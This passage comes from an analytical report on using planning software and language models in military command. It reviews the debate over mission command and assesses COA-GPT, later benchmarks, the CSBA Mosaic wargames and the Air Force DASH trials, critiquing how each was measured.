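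Units report when they finish a task and when certain conditions arise. The commander sets these conditions in the task order, and they may include the task becoming impossible or an unexpected enemy force appearing. The admiral could require the aircraft searching for the crew to report as soon as it detects an air defence radar, and could then decide whether to continue. If the admiral forgets to include that condition, the aircraft might fly on.

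| Step | Who decides | What the other side can block | If a link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the tasks | Commander | The software can block nothing | The commander works from the last guidance received |
| Choose the units | Software makes the list, commander chooses from it | The commander can withhold a unit but cannot add one that is missing | Units out of contact drop off the list |
| Assign the units | Software, using the bids | The commander can reject the result | A silent unit cannot bid |
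| Approve a plan | Commander | The software may find no workable plan | The commander reruns the system without the lost unit |
| Send the orders | Staff at first, software later | The commander can hold the orders back | Other units relay them, and a unit that still hears nothing keeps its old task |
| Carry them out | Units, within their orders | The commander can change the task while in contact | Units carry on, predict what the others are doing, and report later |

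Clark and colleagues specify how the list of units depends on communications, how messages pass between units, and how units carry on when they lose contact. The table's other entries about failed links follow from the design. The main danger in the table is an unnoticed failure. If a drone drops out just after the admiral approves a plan, the plan still looks complete on the screen.

### Moving command to where the links are

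Context-centric C3 applies the same process to a force that has lost some of its communications. In Clark and colleagues' design, every unit carries a copy of the machine control system. When jamming prevents one commander from reaching the whole force, the software divides the force into cells, each under a commander who can contact every unit in it.

The software must also divide the tasks. Clark and colleagues want one commander to handle related tasks, because two commanders who cannot talk to each other may set conflicting priorities. If jamming separates the northern and southern halves of the fleet, the same officer should direct the search for the aircrew and any attack on launchers near the headland. Otherwise one officer might send a helicopter into an area that the other is about to bombard. The systems in the two cells exchange data whenever they can, and predict each other's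 movements when they can't.

The Hudson Institute's 2021 report proposes that command pass to the position with the most connections among those where a qualified person is on duty. Seniority alone would not decide who takes over, so a lieutenant on a well-connected patrol boat might take charge of ships with more senior captains but damaged radios. The report calls this arrangement "heterarchical", meaning that it mixes a network with a hierarchy.

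This makes good use of the surviving links, but it raises questions that armed forces normally settle by rank. Somebody has to decide in peacetime which lieutenants are qualified, and whether they may risk another captain's crew. Jamming also tends to make links intermittent, so if command moved every time the best-connected position changed, a ship could receive orders from three officers in an hour. A practical system would probably need a minimum period before each handover, even though this would sometimes leave the force with a poorly connected commander.

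### The dispute over mission command

Clark and colleagues propose machine control to fix a weakness they see in mission command, which gives an isolated junior officer authority but no planning staff. A frigate captain who suddenly has to direct nine uncrewed boats must plan for all of them while also commanding the frigate in combat. With a machine control system on board, the captain could compare several plans in the time it would otherwise take to make one. Clark argues that this would allow junior commanders to improvise effectively and so support mission command.

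Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, also think mission command leaves officers poorly equipped, but identify a different gap. They argue that it starts with a bias towards decentralised decisions and gives officers no tools for judging where control should lie. They regard understanding the situation as the rarest quality in command. Software that matches boats to tasks would not supply that understanding. A captain with an excellent planner could still fail to see that the admiral ought to make the decision.

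Better software might also remove the reason to delegate. McGiffin (2024), a U.S. Army captain, argues in *Mission (Command) Complete* that commanders historically pushed authority down because they were too far from events to decide in time. If networks and artificial intelligence bring commanders accurate information almost at once, they need to delegate less, and some mid-level headquarters become unnecessary. McGiffin suggests that autonomous units could eventually replace some subordinate units and shift control back up the chain.

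McGiffin's argument and the one Clark and colleagues make depend on opposite assumptions about communications. An admiral with the software can direct the uncrewed boats while the links work, and has little need of the captain's judgement. If the links fail, the captain needs the software and the authority to use it. A navy cannot know in advance which situation it will face. Jamming is likely to be worst when the fighting is hardest, but captains who follow the admiral's software on ordinary days will get little practice at using their own.

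The strongest objection is that junior officers may lose initiative even when they have full authority. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* predicts that junior leaders will tend to follow a machine's recommendations without further scrutiny as their confidence in it grows, especially under time pressure. It also argues that systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect give subordinates little basis for the confidence and initiative that mission command requires. However, the article discusses military artificial intelligence in general, not the model Clark and colleagues propose, and it argues that such systems could give subordinates more freedom if armed forces use them for that purpose.

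A captain who only chooses between three ready-made plans may get good at choosing but never learn to plan. If the software then fails, or has wrong information about the minefield, the captain is still in command but has no practice at planning. McGiffin lists competence, mutual trust and disciplined initiative among the seven principles on which mission command depends, and a subordinate's competence limits how far a commander can trust them to act alone. When a captain's plans come from software, the admiral can no longer learn much about the captain's competence from good results, and so has less basis for that trust.

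In the Marine Corps Gazette (2021), Marine colonel Mark Boone puts training and personal relationships ahead of equipment. He argues that two decades of reliable links and constant drone video moved decisions from captains up to colonels. He says the German system of *Auftragstaktik* worked because officers trained in it from the start, knew one another's abilities and accepted mistakes as part of learning. Boone still wants planning software, as long as it speeds up subordinates' decisions and does not help superiors micromanage them. He does not discuss human command with machine control, but his argument suggests that installing the software would be easier than building the training and relationships needed to use it well.

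Clark and Patt come closest to replying in a Hudson Institute commentary, where they say they want mission command to be the normal way of working instead of a fallback for when communications fail. Field commanders would usually decide the timing and details themselves, using software to find options, and would share what they had learned when contact returned. This answers much of Boone's complaint about interference from above. It also partly answers the worry that commanders would lack practice, because they would make their own decisions every day.

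It does less to answer the objection about dependence. Clark and Patt expect field commanders to exercise more autonomy as the software improves, so an officer's freedom would depend on how good the software is. By that logic, a captain whose software fails should have less freedom, just when there may be nobody else to make the decision. Navies could measure the risk in exercises by switching off the software halfway through and comparing captains who trained with it to captains who trained without it. If those who trained with it plan much worse after that, the objection holds for them. The obvious remedy would be regular training without the software, which navies already have a reason to do because equipment breaks.

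### From giving advice to managing the operation

Clark and colleagues expect armed forces to hand over control gradually, and suggest that the United States might begin with an experimental force. At first, the software would only advise. Commanders would scrutinise its plans, and staff would write and send the orders. As the software built a record of good performance and users grew more confident in it, it would begin to issue orders and manage their execution, while people continued to set the tasks and approve the plans.

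Users' confidence is a weak basis for deciding when to take that step, because users can come to trust a system over a long run of easy tasks and then see it fail at the first hard one. Extending the system's role one kind of task at a time would be safer. After a year of good results, a navy might let the software send refuelling orders but still require staff to send attack orders. The system's record should also include the plans that commanders rejected, since its results may be good only because people stopped its worst plans.

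The change also removes a check on individual orders. An officer who writes out the order for a minehunter may notice that the ship is still in port for repairs. When the software sends fifty orders directly, the commander has approved the overall plan, but perhaps nobody has read the order to that ship.

Managing execution also means changing the plan while it is under way. Clark and colleagues want the force to regroup during an operation, with some units switching roles. If a drone crashes, the software might replace it with another that was guarding a convoy. Asking the admiral to approve every substitution would lose much of the speed the software offers. If nobody has to approve them, twenty reasonable substitutions could leave the force carrying out a plan the admiral never saw. The admiral can limit this by setting conditions in the task order. For example, the software may replace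 any lost drone but must get approval before taking one from a convoy.

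## How software generates courses of action

A system that proposes courses of action (COAs) must produce candidate plans and estimate how well each would work. Clark and colleagues want the software to try every combination of units, test the results by simulation, and use machine learning to speed up the testing. The Hudson Institute suggests reasoning from past cases. Newer research often uses large language models to draft plans from written instructions. One system can combine several of these methods, but each tends to fail in a different way.

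| Method | Inputs | Output | Basis of the score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and optimisation | Units, tasks, limits and a scoring formula | The best assignment found | The formula | A plan that exploits something the formula leaves out |
| Simulation | A plan, and models of the terrain and both forces | A range of outcomes | Success and losses over many runs | Good results against an enemy unlike the real one |
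| Learned prediction | A plan, and records of earlier runs or operations | An estimated outcome | The same measures, estimated | A confident estimate for a situation unlike the records |
| Analogy | The present situation and a library of past cases | An old plan adapted to the new situation | Similarity to the old case, and how that case ended | A match on the wrong features |
| Language model | Written intent, lists of forces and doctrine | A draft plan, revised after comments | None, unless someone adds a separate check | A plausible plan with something missing |

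### Search, simulation and time

The ten units in the strait example can be assigned to the four tasks in 1,048,576 ways. A computer can score every assignment in seconds if the score is a simple formula, such as the sum of each unit's suitability for its task. Optimisation programs save time by discarding assignments in groups. If only two ships can clear mines, the program can drop every assignment that sends both elsewhere. The program then finds the plan that scores best under the formula, even if the formula contains mistakes. If nobody has entered a limit on flying hours, that plan may keep one helicopter crew in the air for twenty hours.

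A simple formula also leaves out timing. A drone and a frigate may both suit an attack on a group of boats, but the attack fails if the drone arrives an hour late. A simulation can reveal this problem because it moves each unit through the plan over time, using random numbers to decide which shots hit. The program repeats the run many times and reports how often the plan succeeds and what losses it incurs.

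If a faithful simulation of one plan takes two minutes, a single computer would need four years to get through the million plans, and a thousand computers would need about 35 hours. Clark and colleagues recognise that a faithful model that takes minutes to run is useless for a decision made in seconds. *Gaining Decision-Making Advantage through Force Design and Mission Integration*, a Hudson Institute briefing by Walton, calls for a system that assesses the "entire option space". With a faithful simulation, that is practical only for a very small force.

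Clark and colleagues propose to save time with a model that learns from past results to predict how a plan will turn out without playing it through. At a thousandth of a second per plan, such a model could assess the million plans in about 17 minutes. They note that deep neural networks can be very accurate but need large amounts of training data closely resembling the data they will process in use. For jamming air defence radars, little data exists, and some of it may come from simulated radars. Clark and colleagues suggest statistical methods that need fewer examples. Even with these methods, if a real radar behaves in a way that the simulated one never did, the prediction may be wrong without any sign of it.

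A sensible compromise would use the fast model to cut the million plans to twenty, then simulate those twenty on separate computers for two minutes. However, the fast model is most likely to be wrong about unfamiliar plans, because it was trained on few similar examples. It could discard the unexpected plans that Clark and colleagues most want the software to find.

Software can avoid most of the search for courses of action by reasoning from analogy. The Hudson Institute argues that software could assess options faster by comparing a new problem with old ones than by starting from scratch, which would let commanders wait longer before ruling anything out. Choosing the right past case is hard. Six boats leaving harbour at dawn may resemble last month's raid in number, speed and direction, but they may be fishing boats if the season opened yesterday. Analogy also favours plans that someone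 has used before, which fits poorly with a strategy of surprising the enemy.

### COA-GPT

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a planning assistant built at the Army Research Laboratory on two versions of GPT-4, one of which could also read a map image. The user enters the objective, the terrain, and a list of every unit with its position. The model's instructions include short extracts from doctrine on forms of attack and defence. The model returns a named plan with a brief rationale and one order for each friendly unit, either to move to a point and fight anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit. The first draft takes seconds, and a final plan takes a few minutes, including time for the user's comments.

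The instructions also require the model to explain why each plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, four of the five tests a human staff applies. Because a language model can write such an explanation for a bad plan as easily as for a good one, the plans were tested in a simulation.

Goecks and Waytowich tested the system in a modified version of the game StarCraft II. A force of 16 units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. Most of the enemy defended fixed positions, and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. A side gained 10 points for each of its units that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost 10 for each of its units that retreated across a bridge or was destroyed. They generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. Because the game is mostly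 deterministic, they attribute the variation in results to differences between the plans. The 50 runs for each version are therefore closer to five independent observations than to 50.

The text-only version of COA-GPT scored higher on average than earlier programs that had learned the scenario by trial and error, while the version that also took an image as input scored about the same as those programs. With human comments, the best version came within 3.4 percent of the average score of a human expert who played the scenario 15 times. COA-GPT needed no training on the scenario, whereas the best earlier method required 112,000 simulated battles.

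The human comments were the same two instructions each time. The first was for the aircraft to attack the enemy aircraft. The second was to send the scout to one bridge and the remaining ground units, in two groups, against the enemy artillery. The experiment tested whether the model could use two prepared instructions, but not whether a commander reading an unfamiliar plan would think of useful ones.

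COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because it gave each unit a single order at the start, while the human expert and the earlier programs could give new orders throughout. Enemy losses were about the same, and the published scoring rule gave no points for seizing the objective itself, so the text-only version's advantage over the earlier programs must have come mainly from moving units across the bridges.

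### Later planners and harder tests

Later systems divide the work between several language models and check the results more strictly. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to explore routes, another to assess the situation, and a third to coordinate the plan. Fixed rules then reject plans that break hard limits, such as the amount of ammunition. In a two-dimensional simulator where bombers and fighters attack a target behind air defences, the full system succeeded 86 percent of the time against a basic enemy, compared with 72 percent for a single language model that wrote the plan in one step. Without the route explorer, success fell to 65 percent, so dividing the work did not always beat using a single model.

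Against a harder opponent than the basic enemy, one that predicted the attackers' movements, the full system succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the single models. In both cases, the planner's designers also built the test.

The newest language models still miss much of what a staff should find in mission analysis. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models the documents for ten fictional crises and asked them to analyse each crisis. Experts had written 1,257 requirements for a good answer, and the best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 percent of them. The benchmark's main group of models met 58 percent of the requirements for points that a document stated outright, but only 33 percent of those for judgements that the models had to infer.

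About six in ten failures were omissions, which are harder for a commander to spot than false statements. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues included no briefs written by people, so their test does not show that a human staff would do better. They also used a language model as the grader, but its grades agreed with the majority of four human planners at least as well as the planners' grades agreed with one another.

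*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945 and found that conflicting reports impaired the models' decisions more than missing ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with full information, 0.74 with 40 percent of it removed, and 0.48 with 40 percent replaced by contradictory reports. The models tended to follow one version of events and ignore the other. Three of the nine models also scored the decisions. Checklists written by military law experts limited their discretion.

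The small models that could run on a ship without a data link did much worse. On a powerful laptop, they took around half a minute per decision, scored about 0.2, and complied with the laws of war in fewer than 40 percent of the cases that tested this. Compressing the models to run faster worsened both their decisions and their legal compliance. Small models may be better suited to a narrower job. In *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026), a model with two billion parameters handled all ten test commands correctly, while some larger models produced commands that satisfied the user but broke a policy. Every command would therefore still need an independent check.

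### Why the scoring rule matters more than the number of plans

Suppose two plans in the StarCraft test move the same number of units across the river. The first destroys all 17 enemy units and loses 10 of its own, and the second destroys 10 and loses 3. Each gains 70 points from the fighting, so their scores are equal. If each friendly loss cost 20 points instead of 10, the first plan would lose 30 points and the second would gain 40. The software would then recommend the second plan, so whoever sets the penalty for losses makes part of the commander's decision.

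The choice of scoring measures is a particular problem for decision-centric warfare, which aims to confuse or delay the enemy's commander. Goecks and Waytowich score plans on crossings and losses, and Huang and colleagues score them on destruction of the target, losses, ammunition, and how closely aircraft follow their planned routes. None of these measures includes confusion or delay, so software that uses them will tend to recommend attrition, however original its plans. Scoring confusion would require a model of how the enemy makes decisions, which is much harder to build than a count of destroyed targets.

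The model of the enemy can matter as much as the points. Huang and colleagues tested plans from the same planners against three kinds of simulated opponent. The table shows the percentage of missions that succeeded in the easier of their two settings.

| Plans written by | Basic enemy | Enemy run by a language model | Enemy that predicts movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59 | 100 | 48 |
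| DeepSeek-V3 | 53 | 53 | 44 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 7 | 67 | 4 |

Qwen's plans look better than DeepSeek's when a language model runs the enemy, but almost always fail against the other two opponents. Judging by the figures, the tests against the language model probably used far fewer runs, so their exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, a buyer who tested Qwen and DeepSeek only against that opponent could easily have picked the worse one.

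An enemy that can choose its reply is also harder to beat than one with a single response. In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) used simple random planners instead of language models and scored each plan on effectiveness (weighted 0.5), cost (0.3) and risk (0.2). The friendly side won 46 of 50 invented scenarios when the enemy had one random reply, and 41 when the enemy generated eight replies and used the highest-scoring one. The friendly plans were the same in both tests, so the drop came entirely from the stronger opposition. The scenarios are very simple, and Vidra and colleagues warn that their score could reward plans that experts would reject.

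They also found that a setting meant to change how the software framed each scenario had no effect, because the program recorded it but never used it when generating plans. An admiral's estimate of the enemy could fail in the same way, with "thirty boats" appearing on the screen but not affecting the plan. Changing the estimate and checking whether the recommendation changes can help reveal this problem.

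Generating more plans does not correct errors in their scores, and can make the recommendation more misleading. Suppose every plan has a 50 percent chance of success, and the software's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the best-looking of three plans will appear to have a 54 percent chance, and the best-looking of a thousand will appear to have a 66 percent chance. If the errors come from too few simulation runs, more runs will reduce them. If the simulation leaves out the missile launchers ashore, more runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting for the omission.

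McDowell and colleagues want staff to be able to adjust the criteria, for example by giving more weight to the safety of their own people or by forbidding certain actions. This would give commanders and their staff back part of the decision. It would work best if the staff could also see how much the recommendation depends on each weight. A plan that still ranks first when the penalty for losing a ship doubles is a safer choice than one that ranks first at only one setting.

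### Teaching the software a false lesson

The Hudson Institute warns that an enemy could use feints and probes to mislead a system that learns without supervision during a war. Suppose the enemy lets three small convoys through the northern channel unharmed. Software that learns only from results would raise its estimate of the channel's safety each time, and might then send the fuel tankers that way. Its records of the convoys would be accurate, but it would be wrong to infer from them that the enemy could not have attacked, because the enemy may have chosen not to.

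Decoys can also mislead a model during a single battle. Huang and colleagues trained a model to help the defenders in their simulator predict the attackers' movements. Against two of the seven attack plans, using the first version instead of no model raised the attackers' success rate from 62 to 90 percent and from 66 to 80 percent. Huang and colleagues think decoys may have misled the model. They then trained a version that treated mistakes about important aircraft, such as bombers, as more serious, and the attackers' success rate fell to 53 percent for both plans. This fits their explanation but does not prove it. The remedy also requires someone to know beforehand which aircraft matter, and an enemy who learned how the model ranked aircraft could try to make its decoys look like bombers. Huang and colleagues leave detecting deception to future work.

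The Hudson Institute's warning suggests a more general defence, in which people review results before the software learns from them. They could ask what the enemy would have had to give up to stage each result. An enemy gives up almost nothing by letting three nearly empty ships pass, so their arrival is weak evidence that the channel is safe. Letting a loaded tanker through would mean giving up something valuable, so that result would be better evidence that the enemy could not attack. A navy could also keep a copy of the software from before the war and investigate when the two versions start to recommend different plans. Both defences would slow learning, even when the enemy really has changed its behaviour and the new lesson is correct.

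## What wargames and trials have measured

Simulations such as the StarCraft test need few resources to compare plans, but they show little about how commanders and staffs would work with the software. Fewer tests have put people in those roles, as CSBA did in its three Mosaic wargames. Since April 2025, the U.S. Air Force has run trials in which programmers build planning tools and military crews try them. The Pentagon's Thunderforge project has also taken planning software to two regional commands.

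### The CSBA wargames

Clark and colleagues set all three games in about 2035 and chose conflicts that seemed unlikely to grow into a large war. In the first game, American forces evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helped its government resist an attempt to overthrow it. In the second, a regional power attacked American allies, and the players had to rescue hostages, protect oil and gas facilities and recover nuclear material. In the third and hardest game, the players had to wear down an enemy network of long-range radars, air defences and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya, and warships and submarines in the western Indian Ocean.

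Two teams played the American side separately. The Traditional team had the force that Pentagon plans at the time would have produced by the 2030s, and it planned much as staffs do today. The Mosaic team had many small and uncrewed units and a simplified machine control system. Clark and colleagues gave the two forces roughly equal total capability. On the Mosaic team, a command cell set the strategy and divided the work among three planning cells, each with a third of the units. The Traditional team could organise itself as it liked.

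In each turn, a team or planning cell chose all the actions it wanted to start at once. The organisers calculated the results with a computer model and reported them to the players, who then planned the next turn at their own pace. The enemy followed a script, which the organisers could change in response to the players' actions.

Most of the technology did not exist, so Clark and colleagues assumed that engineers would have solved four problems by 2035: supplying scattered units, keeping them in contact, building the machine control system, and making the uncrewed vehicles autonomous enough. The supply assumption was easier to defend in the scenarios they chose, because each conflict lasted less than a month and spanned no more than 300 nautical miles, so the larger units could mostly rely on what they carried. A war across the western Pacific could last much longer and cover thousands of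 miles.

The games were meant to test five hypotheses, two of which also made a claim about the enemy's decisions.

| Hypothesis | What the games showed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders can come to trust the software's plans | Players quickly accepted most of them | Whether commanders would trust a realistic system |
| Mosaic forces are more complex, which worsens the enemy's decisions | Much higher complexity scores | Any effect on the enemy's decisions |
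| Mosaic commanders can start more actions at once, which overwhelms the enemy | More simultaneous actions | Any effect on the enemy's decisions, and how much the extra players contributed |
| Mosaic forces and software speed up decisions | Shorter and steadier planning times | How much came from the force, the software or the division of work |
| Mosaic commanders can carry out their strategy better | Only the Mosaic team met its objectives in the third game | Whether it would do so against a live opponent |

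### More complexity, more actions and faster planning

In the third game, at least three-quarters of the Mosaic force packages (the groups of units sent on a task) had higher complexity scores than three-quarters of the traditional ones. This large difference follows closely from how Clark and colleagues set up the game. They gave the Mosaic team many small units and assumed that all of them could exchange data, both of which raise the score. The result confirms that the force was complex, as its designers wanted, but does not show that complexity is useful.

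The Mosaic team also carried out more actions at once, but Clark and colleagues acknowledge that it had more players, which may have allowed it to plan more tasks. They add that the smaller Traditional team may have had an advantage because fewer people had to agree. Nobody measured either effect. Dividing the number of actions by the number of players would have been a simple first check.

The gap narrowed in the third game after returning players on the Traditional team left more of the detailed planning to subordinates. This worked until their force began to take heavy losses. The details of each attack then mattered more, and planning slowed. The fifth turn took so long to plan that the team had no time left for a sixth. The difference in planning times in that game is therefore partly a result of the team's losses, though slow planning may have contributed to those losses.

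Mosaic planning cells issued orders faster than the Traditional team, and their planning times varied less. Players described the software's proposals as "85 percent solutions", so they spent their time adjusting nearly finished plans. But each Mosaic cell planned for only about a third of its side's units, while the Traditional team planned for its whole force, and dividing work this way usually saves time even without software.

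The teams also differed in their forces and their planning tools, so the games cannot separate the effects of the two. Clark and colleagues suggest that the Traditional team might have planned faster with a tool that predicted how a force package would perform, though it would still have had to assemble each package by hand. Two more teams would have helped, one with traditional ships and the machine control system, and another with small units and a human staff. The first would have been especially useful to navies that want better planning but do not plan to replace their destroyers.

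Players quickly accepted most of the software's plans, which Clark and colleagues count as support for the hypothesis about trust. But they also report that players tended to accept plans without much questioning or analysis, because the stand-in software could not simulate a battle and had only extremely simple data on the units. Sceptical players therefore had little to check, though players did question some plans that combined units in unfamiliar ways. The games showed that people will use such a system in a game, but not that they can tell when to trust it.

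### Winning the third game

Both teams began the third game with the same strategy. They wanted to attack many targets at once across the western Indian Ocean, overwhelm the enemy's decision-making and push its leaders to look for a way out of the war.

The Mosaic team started with many attacks, each with only a small advantage over the forces it faced. The team lost many units, mostly small or uncrewed ones, but destroyed some of the long-range sensors and missiles. It then concentrated on the main missile sites, attacking them with a much larger advantage. Once the sites were badly damaged, it spread out again to stop the enemy from rebuilding. It reached its objectives after two of the game's three phases and spent the last phase hunting the remaining launchers and sensors.

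The Traditional team also tried to attack everywhere at once. It lost ships and aircraft it could not easily spare, and had to switch to one operation at a time. In the final phase it was still trying to degrade the enemy's missile launchers.

The Mosaic force lost more units than the Traditional force, but the units it lost cost less than a third as much in total. This is the best evidence in the report for cheap, expendable units, but it concerns attrition, which decision-centric warfare is supposed to improve on. The Mosaic team won largely because it could sustain its losses while it destroyed the enemy's missiles, and it could have done that without confusing the enemy. Clark and colleagues write that only the Mosaic team achieved the aim of the shared strategy, but the enemy was scripted and so had no decision-making to overwhelm. The cost comparison also depends on estimated prices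 for equipment that nobody had yet built.

Clark and colleagues also used a deterministic model, in which the same actions always produce the same outcome, so that they could replay turns with different choices. This is useful for studying decisions, but it leaves out the risk each force faced. Suppose every vessel in a battle has an 80 percent chance of surviving. A force of three destroyers has about a 10 percent chance of losing two or more, which would be a disaster. A force of thirty small boats will lose six on average, and almost always between two and ten. Luck therefore matters more to the traditional force, and could have made its result much better or much worse.

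Three games with different scenarios give only three comparisons, even with a perfect model. Clark and colleagues recommended that later games include a live enemy team and examine what happens when the enemy also has a Mosaic force.

### DASH 1

In 2025 the U.S. Air Force held three trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, each covering one part of battle management. The team behind them works on the Advanced Battle Management System, the service's programme for connecting its command and control. DASH comes closer than the wargames to testing the software itself, because programmers had to produce working tools. Much of the public evidence comes from Deb Henley, a public affairs writer for the Air Force unit that hosts the trials, and from officers who run or take part in them.

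DASH 1, held in Las Vegas in April 2025, tested software for working out what a crew could do about something it had found, such as attack, rescue or resupply it. Four companies and a military programming team built tools to recommend actions that were possible, permitted and desirable. American and Canadian battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then through similar scenarios with the new software, so that assessors could compare the results.

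*Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (Henley, 2025) quotes the initial analysis of Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the programme. The average decision took a seventh as long with the software. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people working alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Cannon said its errors were "on par with human error" after about a week of programming.

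The order of the two phases is a weakness because the battle managers always used the software second, when they had already practised on a similar scenario and knew what the assessors wanted. Practice alone is unlikely to make people seven times faster, but it could account for a smaller part of the gain. Having half the crews start with the software would have corrected for this with almost no extra effort.

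It is also unclear whether Cannon's "on par" refers to the error rate or the number of errors. If a crew proposes ten solutions and one is wrong, software with the same error rate and three times as many valid solutions would produce 27 valid solutions and 3 wrong ones, giving the crew three times as many errors to catch. With the same number of errors, it would produce 27 valid solutions and only 1 wrong one.

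### DASH 2

In DASH 2, held in July 2025, six companies and the military programming team had about two weeks to build software that chose the best available weapon for a given target. The trial compared crews working alone with crews using the software. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and gave 30 times as many options as the crews working alone. Two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

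Estimates of the gain in speed differ. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that runs DASH, told reporters that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. By those figures, the software delivered its set of plans 120 times as fast. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) compared plans per second and got a factor of 400. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's later director, as saying that the machines were 16 times as fast.

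These figures may measure different things. A factor of 16 would make sense if Ohlund included the time that a crew spent reading and checking the recommendations, but Collins does not explain the figure. Including that time would make it the most useful of the three measures, because a crew cannot act on a plan until someone has looked at it. The figures for the number of options also differ, with one giving ten plans against three and another giving 30 times as many.

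Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is about 300 per problem. At 30 seconds each, a person would need two and a half hours to check them all. The software ranked its recommendations by how well they suited the situation and the commander's intent, so a crew could look at the top few instead of checking every one. The quality of those few therefore matters far more than the total. Henley does not report their quality separately or say how many of the 300 differed in substance.

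Henley also reports that the software's accuracy was on par with human performance. Claude was less positive, saying that the software produced more plans more quickly, but that they "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of a weapon with an infrared sensor, which the software had chosen without allowing for cloud. He thought that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. He also blamed the short programming time, and expected later versions to account for such factors.

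Both descriptions could be accurate. If people and software each get a quarter of their plans wrong, the software is as accurate as the people, but many of its plans still won't work. The claims may also refer to different systems, since seven teams took part and their results probably varied. Neither account gives error rates for the individual teams or for the people, so it is unclear whether Claude was describing a few exceptions or a common problem.

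Henley gives validity figures for only one system in DASH 2. Its recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, and she reports that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. That is encouraging, but errors are easier to fix on problems whose answers are already known, so the corrected program would need to be tested on new problems to show whether it had improved.

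Claude's example of an error was an omission, like most of the failures in *MA-Bench*. The War Zone's headline calls the errors hallucinations, but that word usually means inventions, such as a non-existent airfield.

### DASH 3

In September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel took part in DASH 3, which tested complete courses of action. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting warship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the software could produce plans in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. Ninety-seven percent of the best system's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of the people's plans.

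Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* adds that the Air Force itself evaluated the plans. Neither account gives the criteria for passing or states whether the graders knew which plans came from software. Knowing could have biased them for or against the software, since some officers wanted the trial to succeed and others distrust machines.

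Henley and Breaking Defense do not report how many plans the Air Force graded, but the percentages imply a rough minimum. If the graders marked each plan as simply valid or invalid and the Air Force rounded to whole numbers, 97 percent requires at least 29 plans (28 valid) and 48 percent requires at least 21 (10 valid). A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance even with so few plans, provided that each plan was a separate test. Several plans from the same crew for the same problem would be weaker evidence, because one misunderstanding could make them all invalid.

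The scores of the other systems are missing too. Seven teams took part, and reporting only the winner's score overstates how well a typical system did. If all seven systems had the same 90 percent chance of producing a valid plan, and the Air Force graded 30 plans from each, the best of the seven would score about 97 percent on average through luck alone. A true rate of 90 percent would still be far above 48 percent, so luck of this kind would not account for the whole gap. But the other six systems might have scored 90 percent or 50 percent, so Breaking Defense could report only that at least one system made fewer errors than the people.

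Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons to treat the human score with caution. The trial deliberately took participants outside their normal training. Most were trained in air operations, but they had an hour to solve problems that also involved space, sea and cyber operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data, and the organisers put them under pressure on purpose.

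People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and tables on missiles, jammers and other equipment. People forgot parts of it. The company with the best system had put all the data into a consistent form beforehand, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its program, so part of its success came from good human preparation. A fairer comparison would have given the people the same cleaned-up tables, or given the software a new briefing an hour before the start.

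The 48 percent figure also applies to single plans, and staffs usually draft several. If each plan independently has a 48 percent chance of being valid, a set of three will include at least one valid plan about 86 percent of the time. A commander who could recognise a valid plan would therefore usually have one to choose. The chance would be lower if the same gap in knowledge made all three plans invalid.

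Henley reports that the organisers observed no hallucinations, which is an improvement if it holds up in larger tests. But weather, the subject of Claude's example, was not a main part of the trial. The simulation could not fully include it, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97 percent figure is therefore only limited evidence that the software had stopped making the kind of mistake Claude described two months after DASH 2.

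Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational planning, regardless of score, and that generating COAs is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's method for producing a plan that units can execute. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Players in the CSBA games had a similar view of their much simpler system.

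### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force connected the functions it had tested separately. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley) describes the two-week trial, called MASH, in which one program recommended actions against a target, another chose the weapons, and a third added the supporting aircraft and other help the attack would need. Each program in a test came from a different team, and the Air Force Research Laboratory built the software that passed data between the programs.

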